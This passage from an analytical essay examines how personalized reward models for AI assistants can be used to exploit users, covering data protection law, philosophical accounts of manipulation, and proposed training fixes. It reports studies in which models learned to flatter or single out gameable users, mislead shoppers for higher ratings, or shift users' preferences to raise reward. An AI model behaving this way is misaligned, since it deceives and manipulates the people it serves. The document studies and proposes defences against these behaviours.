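Letting users correct their stored models could limit exploitation as well as protect privacy. The provider cannot tell from B's choices how much of the 1.4 weight on praise B endorses, but it could get a better idea by showing B answers with and without praise and asking which kind B wants. The correction would limit exploitation only if the assistant then optimized the corrected weight.

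Some proposals would make profiles expire. The PRISM-X result on two-year-old descriptions suggests that tastes in answers last, so deleting records of them often would inconvenience users for little gain. It would make sense for notes about a user's circumstances to expire much sooner than notes about style. A note that someone was recently widowed soon stops being useful for ordinary help, but a fraudster could still use it years later.

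How completely a user model can be deleted depends on the system's design. A text profile or user vector is easy to delete if it is stored in one place, but the assistant can rebuild it if the conversations it came from are kept. In the federated method of Koo and colleagues, the server has already sent a user's vector to other people's devices by the time the user asks for its removal.

Deleting B's record does not remove B's influence from the shared weights either. B's comparisons helped shape the functions that everyone uses, and a model that has memorized its training data, as LoRe had in the tests by Eldagla and colleagues, may retain traces of individual choices. Retraining without B's data would certainly remove B's influence, but it is too expensive to do for every request. Differential privacy is a partial substitute. When ε is small, training would have been almost as likely to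 produce the same weights without B's data, so they contain little about B to delete.

Deletion also leaves in place any tactic that the assistant has learned from many other users.

### Data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example to predict their preferences or behavior. A personalized reward model fits this definition closely. California's Consumer Privacy Act is even more direct, because its definition of personal information includes inferences used to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends and predispositions. This would cover a susceptibility profile as well as a preference record.

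Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether or not it is readable or correct. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data because they assess the candidate. By the same reasoning, a user vector stored under a person's account is almost certainly that person's personal data.

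A vector separated from the account is harder to classify. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court held that coded data can be personal for an organization that can link them to people, but not for a recipient that has no realistic means of doing so. The status of a leaked or shared vector may therefore depend on whether its holder could match it to a person using other data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of this test to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

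Shared weights can fall under data protection law too. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous must show that the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. This would be harder to show if the model had memorized users' choices.

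The GDPR gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, including health, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection can extend to data that reveals such a trait only indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their partner's name for publication online, and readers could infer a person's sexual orientation from that name. The protection clearly covers a text profile that records an inferred illness, but it is less clear whether it covers a vector from which a skilled analyst could decode one.

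The list omits facts that would be especially useful to a fraudster, such as a weakness for praise, a recent bereavement or sole control of the family savings. A company may therefore need no special justification to store them.

Under EU law, people can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, have errors corrected and, in many circumstances, have the data erased. These rights extend to inferred data, but a copy of a user vector is of little use to the person it describes. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain intelligibly how it used someone's data to reach an automated decision, and that providing a complicated formula is not enough. That duty applies to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing credit, so it would rarely cover choosing a more flattering answer.

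The GDPR also requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not reuse them for incompatible ones, which would often rule out giving an insurer a profile built to improve answers. People can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. But these rules give B less protection from the assistant itself. If a company has told B that it will use ratings to produce answers B prefers, an assistant that flatters B for a higher rating is arguably using the data for the stated purpose.

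## Which uses of a user model count as exploitation

Using a user's data to flatter them into giving a higher rating may be lawful and still treat them unfairly. Data protection law mostly governs information, so it doesn't settle which ways of influencing people are fair.

Suppose an assistant keeps a text profile of B with a few notes. B panics at bad health news, rewards flattery, is often lonely on Sunday evenings, and smokes but wants to stop. B also responds to hearing what most people do. The assistant could use this profile to:

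- soften the news that a scan needs a follow-up appointment
- hold back praise for a business plan that doesn't deserve it
- wait for a lonely Sunday evening to offer B a paid subscription
- urge B to quit smoking by pointing out how many people have managed it

Each use relies on something personal and could change what B believes or does. Many people would object only to the subscription offer, but philosophers disagree about what would justify singling it out.

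### What makes influence manipulative

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The target is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it. The weakness may be widely shared, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or personal, such as a particular fear. Arguments and threats are more open, because the target usually knows what is going on. Lying is one kind of manipulation, but a manipulator can also exploit someone's emotions without creating a false belief.

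Susser and colleagues object to some attempts to shape a choice but not others, depending on whether the attempt is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or helps to correct it. A nutrition label openly helps shoppers think. A cafeteria that puts salad at eye level relies on a bias that diners don't notice, which Susser and colleagues consider plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified.

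Nagging and guilt trips are a problem for this definition because the target almost always notices them. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate, describes several alternative definitions.

| Account | What makes influence manipulative |
|---|---|
| Trickery | It gives the target a faulty belief, desire or emotion, such as undeserved guilt |
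| Pressure | It makes refusal costly, but not so costly as to be coercion |
| Mistake (Noggle, 2025) | It works through a mistake, which may be a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgment |
| Negligence (Klenk, 2022) | The influencer doesn't care whether the method shows the target any good reasons |
| Cluster (Cohen, 2025) | It resembles the clear cases closely enough, with no sharp boundary |

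They also disagree about how bad manipulation is. Most think it is usually wrong but sometimes justified, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Cohen denies that it is even typically bad, because he counts as manipulation the small maneuvers people use to smooth over awkward moments. Susser and colleagues think it always does some harm, even when it serves the target's own goals, because it interferes with how the person decides. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappears, and who is glad but also confused and suspicious about the cause. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to test that claim.

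For a trained system, the most important disagreement is over whether intent is required. When Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated approval, the models learned to single out gameable users without anyone telling them to. Susser and colleagues' definition requires intent, so it covers this case only if the model itself counts as having intentions. Klenk's account fits better, because a company that rewards its assistant for approval without checking how the assistant gets it is negligent in his sense.

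*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) avoids the question by defining manipulative outputs. These are outputs likely to change people's beliefs or behavior by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to damage their decision-making. An auditor can apply this definition without knowing what anyone was thinking. But an auditor who looked only at the text of B's subscription offer would find nothing wrong with it, because the problem is its timing.

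### What exploitation adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. This isn't always wrong, since a chess player may exploit a weak defense. In *Exploitation* (1995), Wood likewise argues that exploitation is not wrong by definition, though people find it shameful to do and degrading to suffer. An older version of the Stanford entry quotes Robert Goodin's stricter view that exploitation violates a duty to protect the vulnerable.

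Exploitation and manipulation can occur separately. A lender who openly offers a desperate person terrible terms exploits them without manipulating them. Someone who tricks a friend into seeing a doctor manipulates the friend but does not exploit them.

For user models, a useful working definition of exploitation is using a person's susceptibility to move them toward an end they do not endorse. This replaces the question of what is unfair with the question of whether B endorses the end, which researchers can at least ask B. The definition differs from philosophers' usage in two ways. It includes pushing B toward an unwanted end for B's own good, with no gain to the person pushing, which most philosophers would call paternalism. It excludes a company that charges B double for a subscription B wants, because lonely people will pay more. That is exploitation in the ordinary sense, so a rule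 based only on endorsement would need a separate rule on prices.

A system could also pass the test by changing what B endorses. Gârbacea calls this preference laundering, in which a system gradually shifts people's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions and then appears to serve them. Guarding against it would require comparing B's answers with what B wanted before using the system, or with the preferences of similar people who never used it.

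### Four uses of one profile

B probably won't notice that the assistant chose gentler words because of a note about anxiety, so the softened news is a hidden influence. Whether it exploits the anxiety depends on what B understands afterwards. If calmer wording lets B take in that the scan needs a follow-up, it helps B as short sentences help a reader with dyslexia. If B ends up thinking the appointment is optional, the assistant has misled B, however kind the motive. Asking B to repeat the message in their own words would show what B understood.

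The fact that no wording is neutral doesn't justify every choice of wording. A surgeon has to describe an operation's risk somehow, and patients may be more likely to choose the operation if they hear that it has a 90 percent survival rate than if they hear that it has a 10 percent death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this kind of unavoidable influence to bumping into other passengers on a crowded train, which doesn't excuse someone who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door.

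Holding back undeserved praise adds no influence, so it is hard to call it manipulation on any of these accounts. It could still be a mistake if B works better with encouragement and knows it. But the assistant doesn't need the note about flattery to hold back undeserved praise. If it praises only what deserves it, it protects all users, including B, without keeping a list of easily flattered users that someone could steal.

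The subscription offer closely resembles an example from Susser and colleagues, who would condemn a psychiatrist for showing ads to people suspected of depression only at the times of day when they were thought to feel worst. The offer to B is also hidden, and it uses a personal weakness for the provider's benefit. The offer need not contain anything false, so the trickery account applies only if loneliness makes the subscription look more valuable than it is. It may not. If the subscription pays for a club where B would meet people, B sees a real reason to join most clearly on a lonely evening.

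Sales data could help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose B accepts 10 percent of such offers at ordinary times and 25 percent on lonely evenings. The extra 15 percentage points are purchases B would not have made in another mood. If people who buy on lonely evenings cancel within a week more often than other buyers, the timing is probably leading some of them to make purchases they do not endorse. The provider could also attach a notice explaining that it chose this moment because B seemed lonely. If sales fell, that would suggest the offer had worked partly because the reason for its timing was hidden, though people might also resent being profiled.

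B wants to quit smoking, so urging B to quit is not exploitation, though the method can still be good or bad. The assistant could truthfully tell B that more than half of American adults who ever smoked have quit. This statistic uses B's susceptibility to consensus, but it is also evidence that quitting is possible. Telling B that their friends are secretly disgusted would be manipulation even if it worked better. B could settle most of the remaining doubt by asking the assistant to use whatever works, since the influence would no longer be hidden. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people willingly seek persuasion from coaching and weight-loss services.

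Without such a request, the case resembles one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend's action seems justified, but an honest way would have been better. If B had no wish to quit, the assistant would be overriding B's choice, even if quitting was good for B's lungs.

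The same record of how B responds to consensus would help a fraudster sell B a fake investment. The four uses differ in what B wants, what B ends up believing and who benefits, none of which the profile determines.

### Whether to build such models at all

Gârbacea holds that the risks of personalization are real but manageable, while the harm from refusing it is certain and continuing. A model trained on averaged preferences imposes the norms of its annotators, who are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, on everyone else. Gârbacea calls this manipulation too, though it works by homogenizing people instead of targeting them individually.

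Averaging imposes norms, but it is not manipulation in most of the senses above, because it doesn't target a weakness or trick anyone. A better argument for Gârbacea's position is that refusing to personalize would leave much of the danger in place, since most of the measured rise in sycophancy in PRISM-X came from pooled training. The same experiment weakens the claim about what users lose without personalization, because individual tuning raised ratings only slightly more than pooled tuning did. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized text tasks, but PRISM-X is closer to what users experience. People with unusual needs may benefit much more than the average user.

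Gârbacea responds to the opposing view that developers should not build these systems at all. According to this view, manipulation, filter bubbles and locked-in values follow from the systems' purpose, which is to learn an individual's psychology and adapt to it, so better engineering could not remove them. Susser and colleagues don't go that far, but they reject personalization as an automatic excuse for collecting more data and recommend care, if not skepticism.

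This view is right that the useful and harmful capabilities are hard to separate, since the same number describing B's response to consensus can serve both. But a developer who declines to store that number does not prevent others from estimating it, and a chatbot can persuade people almost as well without a profile, at least about politics. The case for a ban therefore depends on what future systems might do with months of one person's reactions. That possibility is a reason for caution about long-term records, but a much weaker reason to forbid an assistant from remembering that B prefers short answers.

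Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, focus on who holds the model. A cognitive digital twin is a regularly updated model of how a particular person thinks, used to predict that person's reactions or to act in their name. In one example, a clinic simulates how Diego, a patient with depression, would respond to different treatments. His therapist could use the model to avoid a message that would shame him, an insurer could use it to predict whether he will stick to his treatment, and a platform could use it to find the message he is least able to resist. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that an accurate model of someone's vulnerabilities may be more dangerous than an inaccurate one when its holder has a motive to manipulate.

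Suppose the seller with customers like A and B has profiles that pick the right line for a share p of customers and the wrong one for the rest. Average acceptance is then 0.315 + 0.12p, compared with 0.38 if the seller tells everyone "most people take this one." The profiles therefore increase sales only once they are right for more than about 54 percent of customers, and every improvement after that increases sales further. Regulators often treat accuracy as a safeguard, and for Diego's therapist it is one, because an inaccurate model could record that Diego lacks motivation when he misses appointments because he has no transport. But accuracy also makes the seller's profiles more effective at influencing customers, so Bonagiri and colleagues want oversight whenever a model gives someone the power to intervene in a person's decisions, regardless of how accurate the model is.

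A fourth view is that a system can't serve people without modeling their biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes agents who plan to eat at one place and give in to temptation on the way. If someone sets out for a vegetarian café and stops at a doughnut shop, a system that assumes rational choice would conclude that the person prefers doughnuts, while one that allows for temptation can conclude that the person would rather have reached the café. Similarly, an assistant trying to give B the answers B endorses needs some estimate of how much of B's taste for affirmation is bias, although it can't get one from choices alone.

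This is a good argument for modeling biases, but many protections don't require a model of each person. A week to cancel any subscription would help B and everyone else who buys on a bad evening. Protections need individual records mainly when people need different help, such as the reader with dyslexia or a gambler who has asked a casino to refuse their bets. In both cases, the person can supply the information and say what it is for.

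### Proposed limits on use

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) divide control among three parties. The company that provides the language model must block outputs that are likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence. That company, or the one that builds the application, may add its own restrictions and requirements, such as presenting several views on contested topics. Users choose what they like within those bounds. No party can override a limit set at a higher level.

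This works well for content that is bad no matter who reads it. The subscription offer would pass, because its text is harmless and only its timing is objectionable. Unless the law forbids that kind of timing, the company that profits from it decides whether to allow it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their framework depends on companies acting in good faith or regulators making them do so, and that anyone with enough skill and computing power can personalize an open model without following the framework. They also leave open what principles should decide which restrictions belong at which level.

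Gârbacea sorts behaviors by whether an assistant should personalize them.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Clearly appropriate | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Requires safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable people, emotionally charged situations |
| Must stay the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

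The principle is that an assistant may freely adapt behavior that mainly affects the user, but not behavior that affects others. Flattery fits this principle poorly because it seems to be a matter of tone, but in experiments by Cheng and colleagues it made people less willing to apologize to someone else. Softened medical news is also a matter of tone, but the situation is emotionally charged and the facts are safety-critical. A workable rule would have to depend on how the tone affects the user's beliefs and actions. Gârbacea proposes that companies document their boundaries and employ teams to search for manipulation, that independent auditors check the systems, and that regulators give users rights over their profiles.

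*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) would let an assistant use preferences about tone or length fairly freely. It proposes stronger consent, more transparency, and tighter rules on deletion and use for signs of vulnerability, predictions of emotional states, and inferences about health, politics or religion. These stricter rules would cover the notes on B's anxiety and loneliness, but they might miss the weight of 1.4 on affirmation, which a developer would probably classify as a tone preference. Zhou and colleagues suggest documentation and audits as models for putting such rules into practice, but say they have not worked out who should have the authority to set an assistant's objectives.

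Bonagiri and colleagues add purpose binding, which limits a model to the uses its subject agreed to. Diego could consent to the use of his model for treatment planning but not for insurance. The clinic would label the data, restrict and log access, and put the same limits into its contracts with others. A new use would require new permission, and an independent body would review the riskier ones. The clinic can enforce much of this in software, and an outside investigator can check the log. Purpose binding is less useful when the harmful purpose is close to the agreed one, as with flattery that earns higher ratings.

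### Advertising, prices and loyalty

Keeping user models away from advertising and pricing would remove one motive for exploitation. Companies differ on whether to do this. Meta announced in October 2025 that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalize content and ads on its platforms, though not at first in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta promised not to use conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to show ads. It did not offer users of the assistant a way to opt out.

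OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest plans. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation and, unless the user turns personalization off, to past chats and earlier reactions to ads. According to OpenAI, advertisers see only overall figures such as views and clicks, ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers, and no ads appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. These rules keep B's chats from advertisers, but the system that chooses B's ads can still use them. If that system can learn which ads B clicks on Sunday evenings, advertisers could benefit from B's loneliness without knowing about it.

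Anthropic announced in the same month that Claude would stay free of ads, partly because advertising would create an incentive to look for sales opportunities in personal conversations. Staying free of ads removes the advertiser's motive, but a company that relies on subscriptions still gains when a lonely user subscribes.

The law on personalized prices relies mainly on disclosure. EU law requires online sellers to tell consumers when an automated system has personalized a price. New York has required a similar notice since November 2025, and the state's attorney general enforces the requirement. A notice may lead B to compare prices, but it doesn't stop a seller from charging B more.

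Duties of loyalty would go further. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) that companies should not process people's data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. This duty is modeled on the one a lawyer owes a client. It would cover the subscription offer without proof that the offer was hidden or that it tricked B. The Data Care Act, a bill first introduced in the US Senate in 2018, would have the Federal Trade Commission and the states enforce a narrower duty of this kind.

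Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company can't be loyal to its users when its business depends on exploiting their data and its directors owe duties to shareholders. The objection is strongest for companies that depend on advertising. A duty of loyalty also requires someone to decide what B's best interests are, which is hard when B's choices don't show what B endorses. The duty would be easier to enforce in clear conflicts of interest, such as a sale that B regrets, than in disputes over how much encouragement B should get.

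### What the EU AI Act bans

Two bans in the European Union's AI Act have applied since February 2025 and come closest to prohibiting exploitation directly. One covers manipulation, and it applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
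- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The other ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but the technique need not be hidden or deceptive. National authorities enforce both bans, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

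A weakness that a system has learned about one individual usually falls outside the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. B's responses to praise and consensus, for example, have nothing to do with age, disability or social position. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, loneliness is in principle not a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can experience it. A fraudster's system that targeted people because they were deep in debt would fit the ban better, and so might one that exploited people's dyslexia to get them to sign contracts they could not read.

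B would therefore have to rely on the ban on manipulation, which has no list of protected weaknesses. The guidelines give personalized messages that exploit individual vulnerabilities as an example of a manipulative technique. They also cover systems that learn such techniques in training without anyone intending it, which they note can happen through training on human feedback. The Act is broader in that respect than Susser and colleagues' definition, and it could apply to models like those Williams and colleagues trained.

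The harm threshold is the main obstacle to applying the ban. The Commission counts physical, psychological and financial harm, and considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A $10,000 loss to a fake investment could qualify, but fraud is already a crime. The harm to B alone from a $20 subscription bought on a bad evening almost certainly would not. If a provider sold a million subscriptions this way, lawyers could argue that the buyers together suffered significant harm, because the ban mentions harm to groups, but it is not clear that the argument would succeed. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation.

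The smoker is an easier case. The guidelines discuss a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up habits such as smoking. They conclude that it is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. The Act therefore permits a method that Susser and colleagues would consider harmful in itself.

Consumer law covers some of what the AI Act leaves out. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bars traders from knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment, if this is likely to make the consumer buy something they otherwise would not. Unlike the AI Act, it doesn't require significant harm. National consumer authorities and courts could apply it to a company that targets a recent widow. It is doubtful whether an ordinary lonely evening is serious enough. If an automated system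 had learned from sales data to target people this way, the authorities would also have to show that the trader knew about it.

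## Proposed limits on optimization

Regulators usually act after a system has learned to target lonely people or people who reward flattery. Developers can act earlier by changing what the system is rewarded for. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this but have tested few of them on real people.

### Fixing part of the personal reward

One option is to personalize only some of the weights and keep the rest the same for every user. In the example of A and B, a developer could keep the weight on depth personal and set the weight on affirmation to 0.4 for everyone. B's reward is then 0.31 for answer 1 and 0.44 for answer 2. If the system picks between the answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities, B gets answer 1, the deeper one, 47 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. A gets it 55 percent of the time, down from 59.

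A system that always returns the highest-scoring answer would still give B answer 2 unless the shared weight on affirmation were below about 0.21. Someone has to decide how much affirmation an assistant should aim for, because averaging people's tastes is a poor way to set that weight. A's and B's own weights average 0.8, and at that value answer 2 scores highest even for A.

Features that tend to accompany affirmation can undo the restriction. Suppose the model also has a personal weight on warmth of tone, and that answer 1 has a warmth of 0.2 and answer 2 a warmth of 0.9. If the developer fixes the affirmation weight and then fits the warmth weight to B's choices, the warmth weight comes out at 1.0. This exactly reproduces B's preference for answer 2, so B again gets answer 1 only 30 percent of the time. Without a warmth feature, the fit could instead produce a depth weight of −1.1, which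 would also match B's choices on this pair but would wrongly imply that B dislikes thorough answers.

Fitting all the weights first and then replacing the affirmation weight is better, but this works fully only if the data separate warmth from affirmation. If warm answers are always affirming too, the fit can't determine which quality B likes. If the model splits the 1.4 equally between them, B would get answer 1 in 35 percent of cases after the replacement. Warmth and flattery seem to be linked in real models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

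No published study appears to have tested such a restriction on real users. PRISM-X suggests that the average benefit would be small, because most of the increase in sycophancy it found came from what the tuned models had learned from all users combined.

Assistants that store the profile as text have no weight to fix. For these, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarizing the profile differently, or leaving it out when a task calls for correction or disagreement. That should avoid the extra agreement they measured when a profile came directly before the user's message. However, the system must recognize such a task before it answers.

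### Rewards that people can read

A developer who wants to restrict a weight needs to know what it measures. *FaST* (2025), a method for personalizing models with limited data, uses features with ordinary names, such as precision, abstractness, relatability and emotional engagement. A developer could let the weight on precision vary between users and keep the weight on emotional engagement fixed, while checking whether the weight on relatability starts to have the same effect as the one that was fixed.

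In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model learn readable parts without labels. Their model has several small scoring functions, called experts, that each rate an answer, and a network, called the router, that sets each expert's weight for a given prompt. Adapting the model to a user means adjusting the router. With ordinary training, the router weighted all the experts almost equally and the experts gave similar scores, so the weights meant little. The researchers added three terms to the training loss, which favored using few experts per prompt, using every expert on some prompts, and making the experts' scores uncorrelated.

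They tested this on questions about academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics, without telling the model the topics. For each expert, they took the 50 prompts on which it had the most weight. On average, 85 percent of these belonged to the expert's main topic, compared with 61 percent under ordinary training. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9 to 70.2 percent. However, readability need not make personalization worse. On a personalization benchmark, 50 examples improved the readable model by 25.8 points and the ordinary one by 9.6.

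The labels describe where an expert is active, but not what it rewards there. A router that relies heavily on a "feedback seeking" expert when it serves B could be favoring honest criticism or empty praise. *SparseRM* (2025) is closer to what an auditor would need, because it builds a reward model from features of a language model's internal activity that have plain-language descriptions. In a model fitted to judge truthfulness, one prominent feature was "Negation or disagreement". A strong negative weight on that feature for one user would be a good reason to inspect the answers that user gets, although such descriptions can be wrong.

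### Adding a shared reward, a penalty or a constraint

A developer can also leave the personal reward unchanged and combine it with a general one. If the system averages each user's weights with the mean of A's and B's weights, B gets answer 1 in 37 percent of cases instead of 30. But A gets it in 52 percent instead of 59, because the general reward includes B's taste for affirmation.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) reports the same side effect. In its preference data, everyone preferred safe behavior, but a majority also favored a particular target and supplied ten times as much data as the others. The reward model learned to reward safe behavior but also over-rewarded what the majority favored. Developers who add such a reward to a more specific one need to weight the two carefully, especially if they use different scales.

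A more targeted approach subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that such a penalty is the smallest change to training that keeps a model from becoming more sycophantic. The paper cites experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and it can penalize correct answers because users are often right.

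A single penalty also won't suit everyone. Subtracting 1.0 from the weight on affirmation lowers B's weight to 0.4 and A's to −0.8, so the system would avoid encouragement that A mildly likes.

A penalty for false statements has the opposite problem. Suppose a false compliment adds one unit of affirmation and the penalty subtracts one point. A's reward falls by 0.8, but B's rises by 0.4, so the penalty fails for the user who most likes compliments. Zhou and colleagues argue that requirements such as truthfulness should act as constraints where they apply, so that no amount of user satisfaction can compensate for breaking them. The system would discard the false compliment before comparing rewards. Their argument is conceptual, and developers would still need a reliable way to tell which answers break the rule.

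### Removing the gain from changing the user

A system can also get a higher reward by changing what B likes. Suppose months of flattery raise B's weight on affirmation from 1.4 to 2.4. The same Answer 2 then receives a reward of 2.04 instead of 1.24. Training that rewards a system for its results over many conversations therefore creates an incentive to cause that change.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this incentive in systems that choose content for a feed. They proposed scoring each recommendation by three sets of preferences and maximizing the expected total over time:

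r(xₜ, uₜ) + ν₁ r(xₜ, u₀) + ν₂ r(xₜ, uₜⁿ)

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at time t, and uₜ represents their preferences at that time. The preferences before the system began are u₀, and uₜⁿ is an estimate of how they would have developed naturally. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the importance of the added terms. A system that changes the user's tastes can still gain on the first term, but it will tend to lose on the other two.

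Nobody can observe a user's natural preferences, so the researchers approximated them with what the user would come to like if recommendations were random. To estimate this, they used records of what users saw and chose to train a model of how preferences change. They also had to assume a rule connecting preferences to choices.

They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The figures below are total rewards for two recommenders trained to plan ahead. The penalized version weights all three terms equally.

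| Preferences used for scoring | Ordinary recommender | Penalized recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

By their original standards, users of the ordinary recommender ended up with nothing they wanted. The penalty prevented this, though it reduced engagement somewhat, and it still worked when the system was trained against the learned model of users instead of the true one. The learned model overestimated the ordinary recommender's score under natural preferences, putting it at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalized recommender higher, but a developer who looked only at the estimate for the ordinary one might not have noticed a problem.

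The researchers designed the simulation so that a system could gain reward by changing people's tastes. The method also penalizes every unfamiliar change, including those a user would welcome. For example, an assistant would lose reward for teaching B to enjoy difficult arguments. Random answers from a chatbot are also hardly a natural baseline.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, went further and removed the gain from the objective. An ordinary system chooses the action a that maximizes the expected value of U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is the user's state after that action. Their system instead maximizes the expected value of U(a, Z_ā), where Z_ā is the state the user would have been in after some default action ā. It still gets credit for good answers, but not for extra reward it obtains by changing the user.

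They illustrate this with a robot whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, which is worth 10 points, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The modified robot values the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. An assistant trained this way could serve a taste that B had picked up elsewhere, but would gain nothing by creating one.

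Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting the default by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the user's state usually develops, or keeping the initial state. Beyond a single step, experiments can't determine the quantity the method requires, which is how B would respond to today's answer if B's tastes had developed as if the assistant had given a different one. Developers therefore have to rely on a simulation and its assumptions.

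In a small simulation of content recommendation, all three defaults slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. Some drift remained even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove.

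In a personalized reward model, the developer can do the equivalent of keeping the initial state by fitting B's weights once and freezing them. Later changes in B's tastes then can't raise the score of an answer, as they could if the developer kept refitting the weights to B's latest ratings. But a frozen weight of 1.4 still rewards the system for exploiting the taste B already has, and it goes out of date if B changes for other reasons.

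Both papers report tests on simulated recommender users, not on language models. In 2024, Williams and colleagues, who studied simulated chatbot users, wrote that it was unclear whether any such approach was sufficient without unrealistic assumptions. Their study shares an author with the paper on preference shifts.

### Asking for feedback later

A related idea, tested on both language models and people, protects a user's expectations instead of their tastes. When someone rates advice immediately, the rating depends on how well they expect the advice to turn out, and the adviser can inflate that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delayed the rating until the person had seen a simulated result.

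In their main setting, a shopper needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the product details, but the shopper can't. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the shopper had decided what to buy and learned whether it had the feature. The chatbot can't improve the simulated result by describing the product more favorably, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so even an inaccurate simulation gives it no reason to exaggerate.

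A larger language model played the shoppers during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots with 200 people, who rated the service on a five-point scale before and after they learned the result.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
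| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. The study is the best evidence from real people that changing the feedback can prevent a system from misleading them. However, the participants chose from a few fixed questions, read prepared replies, and weren't spending their own money on a television.

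The method should transfer well to B's subscription, since the provider could ask a week later whether B was glad to have bought it. Praise for a business plan is harder to judge this way, because the outcome may take years and depend on many other things. Hindsight may not help if the flattery has changed B's judgment. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who had talked to a flattering chatbot were more convinced afterward that they were in the right. Delayed ratings would also be scarcer than immediate ones, which is a serious drawback for a reward model that may have only a dozen comparisons from each user.

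### Asking for reasons

Another way to improve the feedback is to have people think about their preferences before the model learns them. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that does this in conversation:

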